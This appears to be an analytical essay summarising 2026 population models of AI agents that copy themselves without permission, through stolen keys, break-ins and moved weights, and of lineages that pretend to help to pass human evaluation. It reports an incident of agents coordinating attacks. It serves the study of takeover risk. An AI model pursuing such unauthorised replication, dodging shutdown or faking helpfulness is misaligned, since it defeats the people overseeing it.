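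Large swings are particularly dangerous for a type with few copies. In the step from 2,462 to 31, about one copy in 80 survives. Suppose ten of the 2,462 belong to a bounded agent and the rest to an expansionist one, and that copies are lost at random. The expansionist type keeps about 31 copies, while the bounded one has only a 12% chance of keeping any. A separate budget would protect the bounded agent's copies from being shut down when its rival overspends. Without one, its owner can still restart it from the stored file, but has to do so before the expansionist copies fill the hardware again.

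## Two 2026 models of AI populations

A type with few copies can disappear through bad luck or because its copies are too few to help one another. Crawley and Tanaka modelled the second possibility in October 2026. A month later, Lo and Zhao published a model in which AI systems depend on people to recover from failures. Neither model includes a type that reproduces slowly, so something else has to limit growth in each.

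### Why a large group can grow when a small one shrinks

Crawley and Tanaka consider agents that add other agents without permission. Such agents might steal access keys, break into machines to run an open model, or move their own weights to an outside server. Each active system that can help add more agents counts as one unit, and a controller and its subagents together count as one unit. An agent recruited from elsewhere counts as a new unit, even though nobody copied it.

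Suppose first that every unit works alone. An attempt takes a time τ and succeeds with probability q. Each success adds κ units on average, and a fraction μ of the existing units disappears during the attempt. The population then changes according to

τ · dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is above μ/κ, whatever its size. If κ is 1, μ is 0.2 and q is 0.1, a population of 16 agents gains 1.6 and loses 3.2 in the time each agent makes one attempt, while a population of 1,600 gains 160 and loses 320.

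If the units cooperate on one joint attempt, its chance of success, p(N), can depend on how many take part:

τ · dN/dt = N(κ·p(N) − μ)

Each success now adds κN units, for example because every member can use the same way in. If p(N) rises with N, small groups may lose more members than they gain while large ones grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. In 1932, Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in water containing colloidal silver when they were in a group than when they were alone.

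Agents have already cooperated in this way. Crawley and Tanaka describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents set up a message board, shared the vulnerabilities they found and coordinated attacks on outside systems. Lo and Zhao report that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in that test took part in breaking into the AI company Hugging Face.

### Calculating the threshold

To work out p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through possible sequences of actions. If each step offers B options, looking one step further takes B times as much work. They assume that each further step solves the same proportion of the cases that still fail, and that N agents do N times the useful work of one. This gives

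p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a tested group of N_ref agents, and β measures the gain from cooperation. With β = 0.035, doubling the group multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−0.035), or 0.976.

Gains equal losses when p(N) reaches p_crit = μ/κ. Setting 1 − p(N) equal to 1 − p_crit and solving for N gives the threshold:

N_crit = N_ref · ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

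In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory finds that 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts, while growth requires 20%. The threshold is then

N_crit = 16 · (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) = 16 · 1.125^28.6 ≈ 463

A group of 16 agents would die out, but 500 agents of the same kind would multiply, so a safety test on the small group would not reveal the danger. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to enlarge agent populations gradually in controlled settings and to measure p(N) along the way.

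The large exponent makes the result very sensitive to β. OpenAI has published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents that tried to exploit known software flaws. Fitting the formula to those results gives values of β from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. The threshold is about 1,780 at the lowest value and 88 at the highest. Each fit uses only three points, and Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits as a consistency check.

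Larger groups have been measured only on other tasks. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave up to 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild existing software without internet access. On the document converter pandoc, one agent's program passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 reached 55%. If these shares behaved like success probabilities, β would be about 0.061 up to 128 agents and 0.042 beyond that. Adding agents beyond 128 still helped, but by less than a constant β predicts.

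### Faster copying lowers the threshold

μ is the loss per attempt, so it depends on how long an attempt takes. If attempts take half as long and daily losses stay the same, μ halves. In the example, p_crit then falls from 20% to 10%, and the original 16 agents already break even.

Palisade's agents needed about 45 minutes per copy. If 10% of agents disappear each day, μ is only 0.003. By the formula, a single agent in the example succeeds in 0.8% of attempts. If each success adds one agent, that is enough to outpace the losses, so the threshold disappears. If an attempt takes four days, as it might on Anthropic's television boxes, μ is about 0.34 and the threshold is around 134,000 agents. In this model, slow copying therefore still limits population growth, and fast copying removes that limit.

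### Adding a limit on machines

Crawley and Tanaka keep κ constant, which means that machines never run short. They note that κ should depend on N if resources become scarce. The simplest way to allow for this is to multiply κ by the logistic factor (1 − N/K). The population then breaks even when

p(N) · (1 − N/K) = 0.20

With K = 100,000 and the other values unchanged, this happens at two sizes.

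| Number of agents | p(N) | p(N) · (1 − N/K) | What the population does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.100 | 0.100 | shrinks |
| 479 | 0.201 | 0.200 | breaks even, but any change pushes it away |
| 8,500 | 0.277 | 0.254 | grows fastest per agent |
| 36,100 | 0.313 | 0.200 | settles |
| 60,000 | 0.325 | 0.130 | shrinks |

Rearranging the condition gives N = K(1 − 0.20/p(N)), which can be solved for the upper size by trial. Starting with p(N) = 0.31 gives about 35,500 agents. At that size p(N) is 0.3127, which gives 36,000, and repeating the step leads to about 36,100. Nearly two-thirds of the places stay empty because losses keep clearing them, as deaths do in the nest-box model. *How Hives Collapse* describes the same pattern in honeybees, where a hive below a critical size collapses and a larger one approaches a stable upper size.

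If the ceiling K is below about 10,300, no group of any size can grow. With K at 100,000, defenders can get the same result by raising μ/κ from 0.20 to just above 0.254. The original formula would still predict growth for groups of more than about 3,400 agents.

The ceiling also determines the outcome of competition between rival types. Crawley and Tanaka leave this out by keeping the mix of agents fixed. Suppose 16 newcomers with the same abilities arrive among 36,100 established agents, and each type cooperates only with its own kind. The newcomers succeed in 10% of attempts and 64% of places are free, so with κ = 1 they grow by 6.4% per attempt and lose 20%. They would have to work more than three times as fast to survive. A bounded agent that stops at 100 copies does badly even on empty hardware, because a group of that size succeeds in only 16% of attempts. It needs outside help, a lower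 loss rate or a larger population than its goals call for.

### When the whole group succeeds or fails together

The growth equation describes the average over many possible populations. Any one population may do much worse, because a joint attempt succeeds or fails for everyone at once. For example, 1,000 agents with κ = 1 and μ = 0.2 succeed in about 22% of attempts. A success leaves 1,800 agents and a failure leaves 800. The average is 1,020, so the equation predicts growth. But a group that succeeds at about that rate, twice in nine attempts, is multiplied by 1.8² · 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.68, so it loses about a third of its members.

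Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations whose growth rate varied at random between a good value and a bad one. In some settings the average population size grew exponentially while almost every population died out, because a few very large survivors raised the average.

A typical group in Crawley and Tanaka's example grows only if the average logarithm of its growth factor is positive. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, this requires a success rate of 27.5% instead of 20%, which raises the threshold from 463 to about 7,800. With only 100,000 places, the typical group shrinks at every size. The threshold depends on the size of the jump after a success as well as the chance of one. If agents arrive in smaller steps, with κ = 0.1 and μ = 0.02, the correction is much smaller and the threshold is about 615.

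Free-riders could raise the threshold too. *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sanchez and Gore, 2013) studied yeast cells that release an enzyme to break down sugar. About 99% of the resulting food drifts away to other cells, so a culture has to start above a minimum size to survive repeated dilution. When Sanchez and Gore added free-riders, which ate the food without making the enzyme, the two types coexisted, with producers at only about 9% of the population. The mixed population was almost as large as one made up only of producers, but much more fragile. After one day of unusually strong dilution, all six mixed cultures died out, while all six producer-only cultures recovered.

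Agents could use stolen access without helping to find it. If only 9% of a population searched for it, the population would need more than 5,000 members to include 463 searchers.

### Lineages that help the people who repair them

Lo and Zhao ask whether selection can favour AI systems that help people even though this reduces their own copying. The individuals in their model are instances, each a fixed amount of compute that can run one copy of a reference model. Instances that inherit the same behaviour, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year.

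An instance is either self-directed, and uses everything it earns to copy itself, or helpful, and gives up a fraction c of its offspring to help people, for example by providing public-health services. Occasionally a failure of shared weights, hardware or infrastructure hits all instances at once. People then restore helpful instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s.

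Consider the simplest case, in which people never misjudge an instance (s = 1) and no instance can recover without them. Let f be the chance of a shared failure per generation, which Lo and Zhao write as p, and let H be the share of a lineage's instances that help. The lineage grows in proportion to 1 − cH in normal generations and to H after a failure. These factors multiply over time, so selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm:

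f · ln H + (1 − f) · ln(1 − cH)

This is largest when f/H = (1 − f)c/(1 − cH), which simplifies to H = f/c. If failures occur every 50 generations on average (f = 0.02) and c = 0.1, the winning lineage helps 20% of the time. A lineage that never helps grows faster until the first failure eliminates it. The method comes from *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012).

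In the general case, people make mistakes and lineages can restore some instances themselves. If a is a lineage's own capacity for restoration divided by the capacity people provide, the favoured share is

H = f/c − (1 − f)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative. The following values use f = 0.02 and c = 0.10.

| How often people judge correctly (s) | Own restoration capacity (a) | Share of helpful actions (H) |
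|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0 |

Helpful behaviour therefore survives only if people accurately judge which instances are helpful and lineages depend heavily on people. Direct rewards favour helpful lineages, but benefits that reach every lineage, such as a richer society buying more chips, do not. If people judge correctly 90% of the time and give the instances they judge helpful extra offspring equal to 12.5% of the normal number, the reward makes up for the disadvantage of helping, and selection favours helping all the time.

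These results also assume that instances of a lineage choose independently, so some can help while others replicate. But agents with identical weights tend to respond alike. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao make every instance of a lineage take the same action in each generation. The only stable results are then full helpfulness and none. With the values in the table, people would have to judge correctly 99.4% of the time, instead of 85.5%, for helping to persist. Even with perfect judgement, helping would disappear once a exceeded 0.006, instead of 0.20.

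### How growth and fast copying weaken the need for help

People's capacity to restore systems may be limited. If that capacity stays fixed while the number of instances grows, each instance's share shrinks, so a rises even though no lineage has become better at restoring itself. Suppose people can restore a million instances after a failure, and a lineage can restore a tenth of its instances on its own. With perfect judgement, selection favours helping 15% of the time at 500,000 instances, 10% at a million and not at all above about two million.

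Helping then disappears for good only if the population can keep growing without people. In this example it can if a self-directed lineage grows by more than 4.8% in a normal generation, enough to make up for losing nine-tenths of its instances in one generation out of 50. Lo and Zhao set no limit on hardware. If the available chips could hold only a million instances, the dilution would stop at that size and some helpfulness would survive.

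Lineages can also invest in recovering by themselves. Selection switches abruptly from favoring lineages that help people to favoring self-reliant ones once the same resources restore more of a lineage through self-recovery. This switch is more likely when copying takes few resources. If 1% of a lineage survives a failure and its copies double every hour, it is back to full size in less than seven hours, perhaps before anyone has decided which systems to restore.

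Shorter generations also reduce helpfulness by lowering f, the chance of a failure per generation. If a failure happens every 25 years on average, f is 0.02 for a six-month generation but 0.0001 for a one-day generation. If helping still means a tenth fewer offspring in each generation, the favoured share falls from 20% to about 0.1%. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the result depends on generation length. When the hardware is full, the relevant length is the time it takes to replace the copies.

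### When both populations last

Selection may favour some helpfulness, but too little to sustain the human population. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as the ratio of AI to people rises. If a unit of helpful activity does twice as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm, at least a third of all activity must be helpful to sustain people once AI's influence is very large, so a lineage that helps 20% of the time falls short. If AI can also outgrow people without human help, the human population in the model declines to zero.

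The human population cannot decline to zero if AI lineages cannot restore themselves. As the number of people falls, each failure removes more of the AI population, so the AIs do less harm and the human population can recover. *Ecological theory of mutualism* describes a similar dependence in plant populations that collapse when they are too sparse to attract pollinators.

In other cases, the outcome depends on chance. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories with the same starting point but different failures, letting people's restoration capacity grow with their numbers. In 52% of the histories, helpfulness reached the level people needed within ten human generations. Early failures held AI back and gave the human population time to grow.

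Lo and Zhao also sampled 400,000 combinations of plausible values, assuming that lineages could not restore themselves. Selection favoured enough help in only 2.4% of them, or 36% when people added a 20% reward. These shares depend on the ranges chosen and are not probabilities of human survival. No data support the assumed link between AI activity and human births, so the limits on helpful behaviour are better founded than the predictions about human numbers.

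### The speed of selection

An appendix shows how slowly selection can work when two lineages grow almost equally fast. With f = 0.05 and c = 0.10, a lineage that helps half the time has an average growth rate only 0.01 per generation higher than one that helps a quarter of the time. If the slower lineage is a million times as common, the faster one needs on average at least about 1,400 generations to catch up, or 700 years if each generation lasts six months.

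Lo and Zhao also simulated lineages that people had selected for helpfulness and then stopped controlling. Over the next human generation, on average at least 87% of actions were still helpful, but selection would eventually reduce this to between 20% and 48%. The median time to get close to the final level was 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 300 to 1,100 years at the same pace, so helpfulness soon after control ends is a poor guide to the level selection will sustain.

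Other kinds of change could be much faster. Lo and Zhao (2026) show in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that selection takes longest when the best type is rare, but agents that learn and test variants of themselves do not have to wait for a rare lineage to spread. Developers can also switch models outright. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), people will probably decide, at least initially, which systems receive compute and therefore which lineages multiply.

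Such control can favour the wrong behaviour if people judge badly. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, evaluators misjudge 10% of instances, helping reduces offspring by 10%, and pretending to help reduces them by 15%. Genuine helpers do best only if the penalty for being judged self-directed is between 12% and 56% of offspring. Openly self-directed lineages win below that range, and pretenders win above it because they always pass the evaluation, while some genuine helpers are penalised by mistake.

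### What takes the place of slow breeding

The limit in Crawley and Tanaka's model is the ability to obtain machines before existing agents disappear, and in Lo and Zhao's it is the need for human help after a shared failure. Both limits are less dependable than slow breeding in animals, because better agents can overcome them and faster copying directly weakens them. Observations could show whether either limit exists in practice.

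| What to measure | Result that would support the model | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Success of groups of 1 to several thousand agents at adding working agents | failures fall by a similar proportion with each doubling | success stops rising before gains match losses |
| New agents per member after a success | constant as the group grows | falls because suitable machines run out |
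| Losses per attempt | the same fraction at every size | larger groups attract more removals |
| Which systems people restore after a shared failure | mainly those that helped people | whichever earn their owners the most |
| Recovery without people | slow or incomplete | complete within hours |
| Behaviour of instances with the same weights | varies within a generation | nearly identical |

Controlled experiments could supply the data for the first three rows, which test Crawley and Tanaka's model. Sanchez and Gore found the threshold for yeast by starting 60 cultures at different sizes and mixtures and following each for five days. A laboratory could do the same with isolated groups of agents, though it would need far more hardware than the published tests with 16 agents.

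The tests of Lo and Zhao's model in the remaining rows depend mostly on events that nobody can stage at full scale. Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that wiped out every instance except those people restored, so even the chance of a failure, f, is a guess. Operators could start by recording which models they restart after smaller outages, in what order and why.
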